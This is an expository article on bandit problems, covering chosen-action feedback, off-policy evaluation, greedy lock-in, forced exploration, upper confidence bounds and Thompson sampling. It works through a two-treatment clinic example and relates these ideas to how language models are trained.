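# Learning the value of actions not taken: exploration, off-policy evaluation and the training of language models

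## What a learner sees when only the chosen action is scored

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the outcome of the action it took. The name comes from an imagined gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The original application was medical trials, which should yield knowledge about treatments while harming as few patients as possible. Web companies later faced the same problem when choosing which advertisement or headline to show, and developers of language models face it now. In each case, people want to know the value of actions that were rarely or never taken.

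### The terms, and two treatments

An action is one of the options open to the learner, and the reward is a number, here between 0 and 1, that scores the outcome. The context is whatever the learner knows before it acts, such as a patient's medical record (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. It can put all the probability on one action or spread it over several.

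A clinic has two treatments for the same illness. Action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.8, but the clinic, which is the learner here, knows neither number. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, so each action's mean reward equals its probability of success. The value of a policy is the average reward it earns in use. Always taking A has value 0.6, always taking B has value 0.8, and taking A three times in four and B otherwise has value 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the clinic has only ever given A, it can estimate A's value from its own records. It would also like to know the counterfactual value of B, the average reward B would have earned had the clinic used it.

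Regret is the reward lost, in total, by not taking the best action every time. Slivkins defines it over T rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

where μ* is the mean reward of the best action and μ(a_t) is the mean reward of the action taken in round t. Every round spent on A costs 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so a clinic that gives A to a thousand patients has a regret of 200 successes.

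### Full feedback and chosen-action feedback

A learner that sees the outcome of only the action it chose receives chosen-action feedback, also called bandit feedback. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives two examples. An internet advertiser finds out whether a user clicked on the advertisements that appeared, but not whether the user would have clicked on others. Doctors learn how patients fared under the treatments they received, but not how the same patients would have fared under the alternatives.

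Investment is the usual example of full feedback, where the learner can score every action and not only the chosen one. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can read the closing prices of all the others that evening. In other problems, the learner can score some of the unchosen actions but not all. In Slivkins's example of a shop that sets prices, a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one, so the shop learns the outcome at all those prices from a single sale.

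In each round of Dudík and colleagues' formal model, the world draws a context together with a list of rewards, one for each action. The learner sees the context, picks an action, and then sees only that action's reward. Full feedback differs only in that the learner would see the entire list.

The table shows five rounds of the two treatments. The middle columns list all the rewards, and the right columns show what a learner with chosen-action feedback sees.

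| Round | Action taken | A, full feedback | B, full feedback | A, as seen | B, as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

The full columns average 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. These rounds are invented to match the true success rates exactly, which five real rounds rarely would. The columns on the right average 0.5 for A, from four tries, and 0 for B, from one. B failed on its only try, which happens one time in five. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate so far, so it would now stay with A and might never try B again.

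Under full feedback the same bad luck would do little harm, because the learner sees a score for both actions in every round, whichever one it takes, and B's average soon recovers. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) states that the regret of the rule "take whatever has the best average so far" stays below a fixed bound under full feedback, however long the process runs, but grows in proportion to the number of rounds when only the chosen action is scored.

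Because of the blanks, the learner also cannot compute its own regret, which a theorist or an experimenter computes from outside. By Slivkins's definition, the regret over the five rounds is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, but calculating it requires both true means. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses another common definition, which compares the learner's actual payoff with that of the best single action in hindsight. B would have earned 4 over these rounds and the learner earned 2, so the regret is 2. Calculating that requires all five of B's payoffs, and the learner has seen only one.

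Experimenters can make chosen-action data from complete data. Dudík and colleagues did this with public classification datasets, one of which had 26 classes and 20,000 examples. In that dataset, the correct label for each example determines the reward of all 26 possible guesses. The researchers picked one guess at random for each example and revealed only whether it was right. This hid 25 of every 26 rewards, but they could still check their answers against the complete table, which a hospital would not have.

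### Why more rows do not fill the blanks

Suppose the clinic always gives A. The standard error of its estimate for A, or the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.05 after 100 patients, 0.005 after 10,000 and 0.0005 after a million. But even after a million patients, the records fit any value of B between 0 and 1 equally well, because no patient has received B.

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain that nobody can plausibly estimate a new policy's value from data gathered by a policy that never takes the new policy's actions. If the two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of contexts, an error of about that size is in general unavoidable. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the new policy departs from the old one for a tenth of patients, up to 0.1 of its value is undetermined, however large the log is.

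A log can be misleading even when both columns have plenty of entries. Suppose half the patients have a mild form of the illness and half have a severe form. A succeeds with probability 0.8 on mild cases and 0.4 on severe ones, while B succeeds with probability 0.95 and 0.65. The overall averages are still 0.6 and 0.8, and B is better for both kinds of patient. But if the doctors give A to all the mild cases and B to all the severe ones, the log will show a success rate of about 0.8 for A and 0.65 for B, so A will look better. More patients would make these two rates more precise without correcting the ranking. If the table also records the context, which here is the severity of the illness, it has four cells, and two of them (B on mild cases and A on severe ones) are empty.

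An obvious way to fill in the missing rewards is to train a model on the observed ones to predict reward from context and action. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) lists it among the approaches that fail and gives an extreme example, in which a log contains action *a* a million times and action *b* a hundred times. If the model has to trade accuracy on one action against accuracy on the other, it will overwhelmingly favour *a*. An error of 0.3 on every *b* row adds only about 0.000009 to the average squared error over the log. But the policy then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, which may well be *b*. The paper adds that the problem is worse when *b* never occurs.

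*Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization* (Langford, 2017) gives an example with two contexts and two actions. The deployed policy takes action 1 in context 1 and action 2 in context 2, and observes rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. A predictor fitted to these rewards predicts 0.5 for the untried action in each context. A policy that chooses the action with the highest prediction still takes action 1 in context 1, since 0.8 is higher than 0.5, but switches to action 1 in context 2, since 0.5 is higher than 0.2. It then observes a reward of 0.3 for the new action. Refitting the predictor gives the following table.

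| Context | Action | Observed | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | | 0.514 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.2 |

Langford's predictor is exact on both cells that the policy now visits. But it predicts 0.514 for the cell with the best reward in the table, which is 1, and since 0.514 is below 0.8, the policy doesn't choose that action. The predictor also misses the older observation of 0.2, but a better fit wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the model adds one effect for the context and one for the action, and matches all three observed cells. Under action 1, the reward is 0.5 higher in context 1 than in context 2, so the model predicts 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for the unobserved cell. That is still below 0.8, so the policy still never tries the action worth 1.

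Langford concludes that generalisation is not enough and that the learner must also explore. He adds that a predictor's errors are no substitute for exploration. The mistaken estimate of 0.5 led to a new trial in context 2 only by accident, and no such accident happened in context 1.

Testing a model on rows held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not reveal its errors about unchosen actions. The held-back rows come from the same log and also lack the rewards for those actions, so a model can pass the test and be wrong about everything the log leaves out. Dudík and colleagues attribute part of the problem to fitting the model without knowing which policy it will later be used to evaluate, so it may be most accurate for actions that policy never chooses. More data may not help either. Agarwal and Kakade point out that when a linear model is fitted to a strongly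 non-linear reward, its error need not shrink as the log grows.

Reward models can still be useful. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the true reward and the model are both linear, the estimate can be good after relatively little data. Langford, who otherwise criticizes the direct method, sees some value in it alongside careful exploration. But in these cases the estimates of unobserved rewards rely on an assumption about how contexts and actions resemble one another, and we cannot use the log to confirm that assumption for context-action pairs it does not contain.

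### Gathering the data and reading it

Scoring only the chosen action creates two separate tasks: choosing actions that will be informative, and drawing valid estimates from actions already taken.

A learner explores when it chooses actions for the information they give. Seldin explains that it risks missing a good action if it explores too little, and keeps losing reward on bad ones if it explores too long. Regret is the natural measure of the learner's performance because it counts both kinds of loss.

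*ICML and KDD 2010 Tutorial on Learning Through Exploration* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2010) describes work on existing records as learning from logged data in which the exploration decisions have already been made. The policy that gathered the log is the logging policy, and the policy to be evaluated is the target policy. Data that the target policy gathered itself is on-policy, and a plain average of its rewards estimates the policy's value. Data from any other policy is off-policy, and off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's value from such data. Agarwal and Kakade treat this as a counterfactual question about what would have happened had the target policy been in charge when the data was collected. The answer predicts the future only if future patients resemble the logged ones. Agarwal and Kakade also note that anyone who knows the target policy in advance can follow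 it on, say, half of the rounds, but usually nobody knows it in advance or there are many candidates.

The mild and severe cases show that exploration can succeed while the analysis of its data fails. Suppose the doctors relax their rule and, at random, give one mild patient in ten B and one severe patient in ten A. The records now include both treatments for both groups. The raw success rates are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 for A and 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.68 for B, so an analyst who compares only these two numbers will still pick the worse treatment. Comparing the treatments within each group shows that B is better in both, with 0.95 against 0.8 among the mild cases and 0.65 against 0.4 among the severe ones. Under the doctors' original rule, no analyst could have reached this conclusion without an assumption from outside the data. Much of the work on logged data since 2000 concerns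 estimators that make this kind of correction when there are too many contexts to compare one at a time.

### Language models in the same terms

These terms fit language models fairly well. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and the model is the policy, since it gives every possible response a probability; *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) sets the problem up in this way. The score comes from a person, from a reward model (a second model that developers train on human judgements to predict how good a response is), or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) presents the source of the score as the main difference between reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an automatic check. A person who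 compares two responses gives a preference without an absolute score, which Seldin classes separately as dueling feedback. Researchers can also define actions as smaller steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each token, a word or a piece of one, as an action, with a reward of zero until the answer is complete, and in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) an agent takes a series of actions such as code edits and tool calls. Treating the whole response as one action stays closest to the example of A and B, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) runs its experiments on contextual bandits and language models side by side. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so nearly every cell in the table will stay blank. However, a developer can give the model the same prompt again, unchanged, and score a second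 response, which is not possible with a patient.

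## Greedy learning and forced exploration, from 1952

One failure of B can keep a greedy clinic on A, as in the table of five rounds. Suppose the clinic gives each treatment to one patient and is greedy from then on. B fails with probability 0.2 and A succeeds with probability 0.6, so both happen with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. B's estimate is then 0. A's estimate will drift down from 1 towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because the first success stays in the average, so the clinic never tries B again. Out of 100 clinics that start by trying each treatment once, about 12 will give the worse treatment to every later patient.

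The true share is higher than 12%. Both treatments fail on their first try with probability 0.08, and if the clinic breaks ties at random, A is then the first to succeed with probability 3/7. B's estimate stays at 0 in these cases, which adds about 3.4 percentage points. Some clinics also drop B after an early success, when a failure or two pulls its average below A's. Counting only the 12%, clinics lose an average of 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 successes a round, or 24 over 1,000 patients and 240 over 10,000.

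### Why underestimates last

A greedy learner corrects its overestimates, because it keeps taking an action that looks good and the new results bring the average down. It doesn't correct an underestimate that puts an action below another action, because it stops collecting results for the lower one.

The difference is large even in a simple problem. Suppose a learner has a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1 or 0. It starts with the risky option and keeps taking it until the average observed reward falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as failures outnumber successes. If the risky option's true average reward is 0.4, the learner is certain to leave it, after five tries on average. If the true average is 0.6, the learner should stay, but the standard formula for a random walk gives a probability of 0.4/0.6 that failures will at some point outnumber successes.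 Two learners in three therefore eventually switch to the safe option and never return.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, hot or cold. Observers often describe people and organisations as averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March argue that learning from experience can produce the same behaviour without either attitude. The learners in the example have no dislike of risk, yet most of them end up with the safe option when the risky one is better. Learning from experience also works against new alternatives, because bad luck distorts a short record more easily than a long one.

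Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, adapts less precisely or remembers its results less reliably. A slow learner does not drop an action after one bad result, but it also takes longer to drop a bad action, a drawback that Denrell and March acknowledge.

The same asymmetry distorts the averages in the learner's records. Take an action worth 0.5 that a learner retries only after a success. Half the time the first try fails, and the recorded average stays at 0. Otherwise the learner tries again and ends up with an average of 1 or 0.5, which is 0.75 on average. After two rounds, the expected value of the recorded average is

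$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

No individual result is biased here. If 1,000 learners did this, they would make about 1,500 tries and see about 750 successes, so the pooled success rate would be the correct 0.5. The mean of their 1,000 separate averages would still be 0.375, because learners who failed on the first try would stop there, while those who succeeded would try again and some would then fail, lowering their averages. A learner working alone has no pooled rate to use, only its own average, which is too low in expectation.

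*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that this is general. The proof assumes that, other things being equal, a better record for an action never makes the learner less likely to choose it. With more than two actions, it also assumes that when the learner doesn't choose an action, that action's results don't affect which of the others it chooses. Under these conditions, the expected average of every action's results is at or below the action's true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the learner takes the action doesn't depend on that action's own results.

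Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for the bias when a greedy learner tries each of two actions once and then repeats the one that did better. If ties go to A, A's expected average is 0.504 instead of 0.6, and B's is 0.768 instead of 0.8. Both actions look worse than they are, but A is underestimated more, so the bias can favour the better action. The learner goes wrong in individual runs where the better action has an unlucky start. In simulations with three actions and 500 rounds, the best action's bias levelled off below zero under the greedy rule. It soon faded under a rule that also took into account how few times the learner had tried each action.

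In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell showed that the negative bias remains even when a learner takes a disappointing action less often instead of dropping it. He also showed that most Bayesian learners, who start from prior beliefs and update them by the rules of probability, underestimate an action's value.

### Robbins's schedule

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias. A player makes a fixed number of tosses, earns a dollar for each head and wants to earn as much as possible. Robbins first examined the rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail.

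On average, this rule gives B to five patients in a row before switching, and A to two and a half. B therefore gets two-thirds of the patients, and the average success rate is 0.733. This is better than the 0.7 average from choosing a treatment at random and keeping it, but worse than the 0.8 from always using B. The rule can't get stuck on A, but it can't settle on B either, because it uses only the latest result. Robbins calculated that its long-run loss is at most about 17 cents a toss for any pair of coins, compared with as much as 50 cents for sticking with a coin picked at random.

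His remedy uses the whole record and adds forced trials. Before starting, the player chooses two infinite lists of rounds. The lists don't overlap, and they thin out so that the share of rounds on either list tends to zero. The player must toss coin A on rounds in the first list and coin B on rounds in the second, whatever the results so far. On all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the higher average.

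The clinic could give A on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and B on rounds 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. Because the lists never end, each treatment's average approaches its true success rate, and after some point the clinic ranks the treatments correctly on every ordinary round. Compulsory trials take up about 200 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 2%, and about 2,000 of the first million, or 0.2%. Robbins showed that with such a schedule the average reward tends, with probability 1, to that of the better action. The proof covers any two sources of reward with finite means, not only coins.

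This guarantee concerns the average, so total regret can keep growing. The compulsory trials of A lose 20 successes in the first 10,000 rounds and 200 in the first million. A sparser schedule would lose fewer, but a clinic with a wrong ranking would wait longer for the trials that correct it. Robbins acknowledged that he didn't know which rule was best for a given number of tosses.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit Robbins with identifying greedy lock-in and proposing forced exploration to prevent it. Forced exploration means taking actions other than the apparent best, on a set schedule or with a set probability, to learn. In 1985 Lai and Robbins replaced the fixed schedule with confidence bounds that adapt to the results.

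### Explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy

The simplest form of forced exploration is the explore-then-commit algorithm, which takes each action a fixed number of times and then takes the one with the higher average reward in all remaining rounds.

Suppose the clinic gives each treatment to 40 patients. The difference between the two observed success rates has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √((0.24 + 0.16)/40) = 0.1. A does better in the trial only if the difference falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 2.3% by the normal approximation. Giving A to 40 patients loses an expected 40 × 0.2 = 8 successes, whichever treatment the clinic then chooses. Over 1,000 rounds, the risk of committing to A adds 0.023 × 0.2 × 920, or about 4, for an expected loss of about 12. Over 10,000 rounds, it adds about 45, for a total of about 53. The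 table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer trials.

| Trials of each treatment | Chance of committing to A | Expected loss, 1,000 rounds | Expected loss, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9% | 19 | 161 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 12 | 53 |
| 100 | 0.08% | 20 | 22 |

Forty trials is the best of these choices for 1,000 patients, but 100 is much better for 10,000. The right number also depends on the gap between the treatments, which the clinic is trying to find out. If A succeeded with probability 0.78 instead of 0.6, the clinic would commit to the wrong treatment about 41% of the time after 40 trials of each, although each mistake would lower expected successes by only 0.02 a round. However long the trial period is, a clinic that commits to A cannot switch later.

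The epsilon-greedy algorithm keeps experimenting throughout the run. In each round, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best so far. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the clinic gives the apparently worse treatment to 5% of its patients, so if its first trial of B failed, it will try B again about once every 20 rounds. If A's estimate is 0.6, two successes in a row raise B's estimate to 2/3, above A's. Those two trials take about 40 rounds on average, and both succeed with probability 0.64.

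The random trials continue even after the clinic ranks B first, so 5% of patients still get A and the clinic loses an expected 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 successes a round forever. That comes to 10 over 1,000 rounds, 100 over 10,000 and 10,000 over a million, before counting any early mistakes. Over a million rounds, explore-then-commit with 40 trials of each treatment has a smaller expected loss, about 4,560. But nearly all of that comes from the 2.3% of clinics that choose wrongly and lose about 200,000 successes each, while epsilon-greedy clinics all lose about the same, much smaller amount. A developer running only one such system may well prefer epsilon-greedy because its loss is more predictable.

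Lowering ε over time removes the permanent loss. If ε equals 1 divided by the square root of the round number, the clinic makes about 200 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds, as many as under the schedule of squares. But if ε falls too fast, lock-in becomes possible again. For example, if ε equals 1 divided by the square of the round number, the expected number of random choices is only about 1.6 in total, however long the clinic continues.

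Forced trials also don't make the overall averages unbiased. The proof by Nie and colleagues covers epsilon-greedy, since that algorithm still takes an action more often when its results have been good. An analyst who wants an unbiased average can average only the forced trials in a schedule like Robbins's, because their timing doesn't depend on the results, but this leaves a much smaller sample.

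### Rothschild's seller

These algorithms force the learner to experiment. An economist would ask how many experiments a learner would choose to make if it planned ahead. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices over an endless future and discounts later profits, so a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise Rothschild's question as whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to end up with complete information about demand. In general, the answer is no. Rothschild called this outcome incomplete learning, the term now used when a learner settles permanently on a wrong estimate because it no longer takes the actions that would correct it.

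Suppose the clinic knows that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and believes that B is equally likely to have a success probability of 0.8 or 0.2. A success in the next round counts 0.85 as much as one now, a success in the round after that 0.85² as much, and so on. Always giving A then yields an expected discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.85) = 4 successes. Giving B once, and staying with it only if it succeeds, yields about 4.13, so the clinic tries B.

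If the trial fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that B is the good treatment from 0.5 to 0.2. B's expected success rate is now 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so another trial would cost 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28. Even if that trial revealed the truth about B with certainty, the clinic would have only a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.2 in every later round. In today's terms, that is worth

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times \frac{0.85}{1-0.85} \approx 0.227$$

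which is less than the cost. The clinic therefore gives A. Since giving A provides no information about B, the clinic faces exactly the same calculation in the next round and gives A again, forever.

This clinic gives up on B as soon as failures outnumber successes. If B is the good treatment, the clinic still gives up on it with probability 0.2/0.8, or one in four, by the random-walk formula from the safe and risky options. So a quarter of such clinics end up with the worse treatment even though they follow the optimal policy.

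Unlike the greedy clinic, this one considers the future. It knows that B may be better, but it stops because it would lose more on the next trial than it could gain from the information. More patience lowers the risk of abandoning a good B but doesn't remove it. If a success next round counted 0.99 as much as one now, then by the same kind of calculation the clinic would still give up by the time failures outnumbered successes by three, and it would make this mistake at least once in 64 times.

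Robbins's result is compatible with Rothschild's because Robbins uses the learner's long-run average reward, while Rothschild discounts later rewards. Losses from any finite number of experiments, however large, don't affect a long-run average, so a learner judged by it never has a reason to stop experimenting. A learner who discounts may have one, because each experiment gives up reward now and brings most of its benefit later, when it counts for less. In the clinic, whether to discount is partly an ethical question, since it means counting a later patient's recovery for less than an earlier patient's.

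Later economists extended the finding beyond a finite set of prices. McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who can charge any price may also stop learning under the optimal policy, and Harrison and colleagues stress that discounting is crucial to his result. Easley and Kiefer showed in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) that under general conditions the learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. In some of the problems they studied, the optimal policy does lead to complete learning.

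### Estimates drawn to an uninformative point

A learner can also stop learning while it is still adjusting its actions. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller is unsure which of two demand curves is correct. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the other. Both curves give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale at that price provides no evidence about which is correct.

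Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue under its current beliefs. When it gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 1, so the next customer's decision leaves the belief and the price unchanged. The seller earns 0.5 per customer, although the best price would earn about 0.544 on the first curve or 0.533 on the second. Harrison and colleagues proved that prices can converge to such a point under this short-sighted policy, and that two modified versions keep the expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

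Keskin and Zeevi analyse this trap in a wider family of problems, where the learner chooses a number, such as a dose or a price, and observes a noisy response. In the simplest case, the response is θx plus noise, where x is the learner's choice and θ is an unknown constant. After each round the learner estimates θ from all its data by least squares, then chooses the x that would be best if the estimate were right.

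Their main example has θ = 2.5, and the learner always sets x to its estimate minus 1. If the estimate approaches 1, x approaches 0, and the response becomes almost pure noise. The estimate then hardly moves, so the next x is also close to 0. Keskin and Zeevi simulated this process 2,000 times. In 20% of the runs, the estimate settled at 1 instead of 2.5 and was still there after 30,000 rounds.

They measure information as the sum of the squares of the chosen values of x. The estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to 1 if it stays finite. These are the only possible outcomes in this example, whereas in the clinic many different low estimates of B can last forever. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the trap has a positive probability whenever some possible estimate leads to an uninformative choice and differs from the truth. If no possible estimate leads to an uninformative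 choice, the same greedy procedure always finds the truth.

Changes in the environment do not reliably help the learner. When θ moved up and down within fixed limits, 20% of the runs again ended at 1, as did about 45% when θ followed a random walk. The learner did much better when θ drifted steadily away from 1, because the responses then became more informative.

Keskin and Zeevi limit the learner's memory instead of forcing it to explore. The learner still chooses the x that is best according to its current estimate, but it keeps x fixed for a block of rounds and then computes a new estimate from that block alone. Each block must be long enough to provide a required amount of information, so its length is inversely proportional to the square of x. A choice of 0.1 therefore needs a block roughly a hundred times as long as a choice of 1.

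In the original procedure, old data holds the estimate near 1, and each new response is too weak to move it. With limited memory, the learner discards the old data and waits until the weak responses add up to a reliable new estimate. Keskin and Zeevi prove that this prevents incomplete learning when θ is constant. In their simulations of the same example, the final estimate was within 5% of the truth in more than 95% of runs. These results concern the accuracy of the estimates, and a learner may have to stick with a poor choice for a long time to get an accurate estimate.

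This remedy assumes that every choice the learner makes provides some information about θ. That is true in Keskin and Zeevi's model, because only one choice is uninformative and continuous noise keeps the learner from ever landing exactly on it. But in the clinic, a block that contains only A patients can't correct B's estimate, however long it is. The clinic could try B again whenever its recent records contain no B patients, but those trials would be forced exploration.

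## Exploration guided by uncertainty, from 1985

Forced exploration continues at a preset rate, regardless of the evidence against an action. A learner could instead try each action as often as the remaining doubt about it warrants. How often that is depends on the minimum number of times a learner must try a worse action, a question that Robbins left open in 1952 and Lai and Robbins answered in 1985.

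### The least a learner must lose

Before the clinic can stop giving A, it has to rule out that A is really the better treatment and has merely been unlucky. If A's true success probability were 0.8, the probability of seeing a success rate of only 0.6 among n patients would be roughly e^(−0.105n). The number 0.105 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. It measures how much evidence each patient adds, on average, that a treatment with a success rate of 0.6 does not have one of 0.8:

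$$\mathrm{kl}(0.6,\,0.8)=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}\approx 0.105$$

A clinic that wrongly drops A can expect fewer successes in every later round. Over 10,000 rounds, it therefore needs to reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1 in 10,000, which takes ln(10,000)/0.105, or about 88, trials of A. If B is better, each of those trials yields 0.2 fewer successes on average than a trial of B, so the clinic loses about 18 successes in total.

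Lai and Robbins proved that, in the long run, no consistently good learner can lose less. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the result as

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^{*}}\frac{\mu^{*}-\mu_a}{\mathrm{KL}(a,a^{*})}$$

where the sum runs over the worse actions and KL(a, a*) is the divergence between action a's rewards and the best action's. Because of the logarithm, the unavoidable loss grows very slowly. It is about 18 over 10,000 rounds and about 26 over a million.

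The theorem assumes that the rewards come from a known family of distributions with one unknown number per action, such as a success probability. It also assumes that the learner is consistent, meaning that its expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the family. This excludes a clinic that always gives B, because it would lose 0.2 successes a round if the two success rates were swapped, even though it has no regret here. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) showed that no logarithmic lower bound holds in general for learners that only have to bring their average regret to zero, which is all that Robbins's schedule guaranteed.

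The bound is also asymptotic, so 88 and 18 are guides, not strict minimums. If A succeeded with probability 0.78, the divergence would be about 0.00122, and the formula would give about 5,700 trials of A in the first 1,000 rounds. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) points out that the bound is not very informative over a finite run when some actions are very close to the best. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, proved that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while the learner can't yet tell the actions apart, and becomes logarithmic only in a final phase that many applications never reach. In their simulation of six actions with success probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, the regret of Thompson sampling, an algorithm described below, stayed under the lower bound unless the run was extremely long.

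### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also introduced an algorithm that attains their bound. It scores each action by its upper confidence bound, the highest average reward that is plausible given its past rewards. Their version went through the actions in turn and compared each one's upper confidence bound with the current leader's average reward. Ren and Zhang describe how Lai simplified this to a single score per action in 1987, and Auer and colleagues gave a very simple score in 2002, with a guarantee for any finite number of rounds.

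The learner first tries every action once. In round t, it gives each action the score

$$\hat{\mu}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where the first term is the action's average reward so far and n_a is its number of trials. The learner takes the action with the highest score, records the reward and recalculates. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that an average of n_a independent trials falls short of the true mean by more than this bonus is at most 1/t⁴, so the score rarely underestimates an action.

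Suppose that at t = 1,000 the clinic has given A to 900 patients, with an average of 0.60, and B to 100, with an average of 0.50. A's bonus is √(13.8/900), or about 0.12, and its score is 0.72. B's bonus is √(13.8/100), or about 0.37, and its score is 0.87. The clinic therefore gives B to the next patient, although B's average is lower. If B kept succeeding half the time, the clinic would give it to about 180 more patients before B's score fell to A's.

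After one success for A and one failure for B, a greedy clinic would choose A forever, but a clinic that uses upper confidence bounds tries B again by round 7 at the latest, even if A has succeeded every time. Upper confidence bounds never permanently exclude an action, however bad its record, because ln t keeps growing while the action's number of trials stays the same.

The loss depends on the constant inside the square root. When the constant is 2, the scores of A and B are about equal after 10,000 rounds if A has been tried about 310 times, which gives a loss of about 62. Explore-then-commit with 100 trials of each treatment loses only about 22, but a clinic would have chosen 100 only if it knew the gap and the number of patients. Auer and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the expected loss is below about 370. Ren and Zhang point out that the best constant in that guarantee is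 16 times smaller, and later proofs allow the 2 in the score to be replaced by any value above 1/2. At 1/2, the same calculation gives about 94 trials of A and a loss of 19, close to Lai and Robbins's figure. A variant called kl-UCB replaces the square root with a limit based on the divergence itself and attains their bound exactly in the long run.

The advantage over a fixed exploration phase is clearest when the gap is unknown. Slivkins shows that even if the length of such a phase is tuned to the number of rounds, T, worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The best confidence-bound algorithms reduce this to √T, the lowest possible rate. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, regret is 10,000 with a fixed exploration phase and 1,000 with the best confidence-bound algorithms.

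### Thompson sampling

Half a century earlier, in 1933, Thompson proposed a way to divide patients between two drugs. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his proposal as giving the first drug to a share P of the next patients and the second to the rest, where P is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the first drug is better.

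The clinic can do this without calculating P. For each treatment, it starts by assuming that all success probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, a curve centred near the observed success rate that narrows as results accumulate. For each patient, the clinic draws one random number from A's distribution and one from B's, gives the treatment with the higher number, and updates that treatment's distribution with the result.

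After one success for A and one failure for B, this clinic chooses B with probability 1/6. If A's record then settles at 0.6, the probability is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and it stays there until the clinic has new results for B. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would give the treatment that looks worse to 5% of patients, both at this point and after a million rounds. Thompson sampling tries B often while its success rate is very uncertain, and the share of patients who get A shrinks towards zero as results accumulate. With the records from round 1,000, it would choose B with a probability of about 3%, whereas the upper confidence bound chose B with certainty.

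The randomness in Thompson sampling also helps when results are delayed. If the clinic must treat 50 patients before it learns any results, it will give all 50 the same treatment if it uses upper confidence bounds, but divide them among treatments if it uses Thompson sampling.

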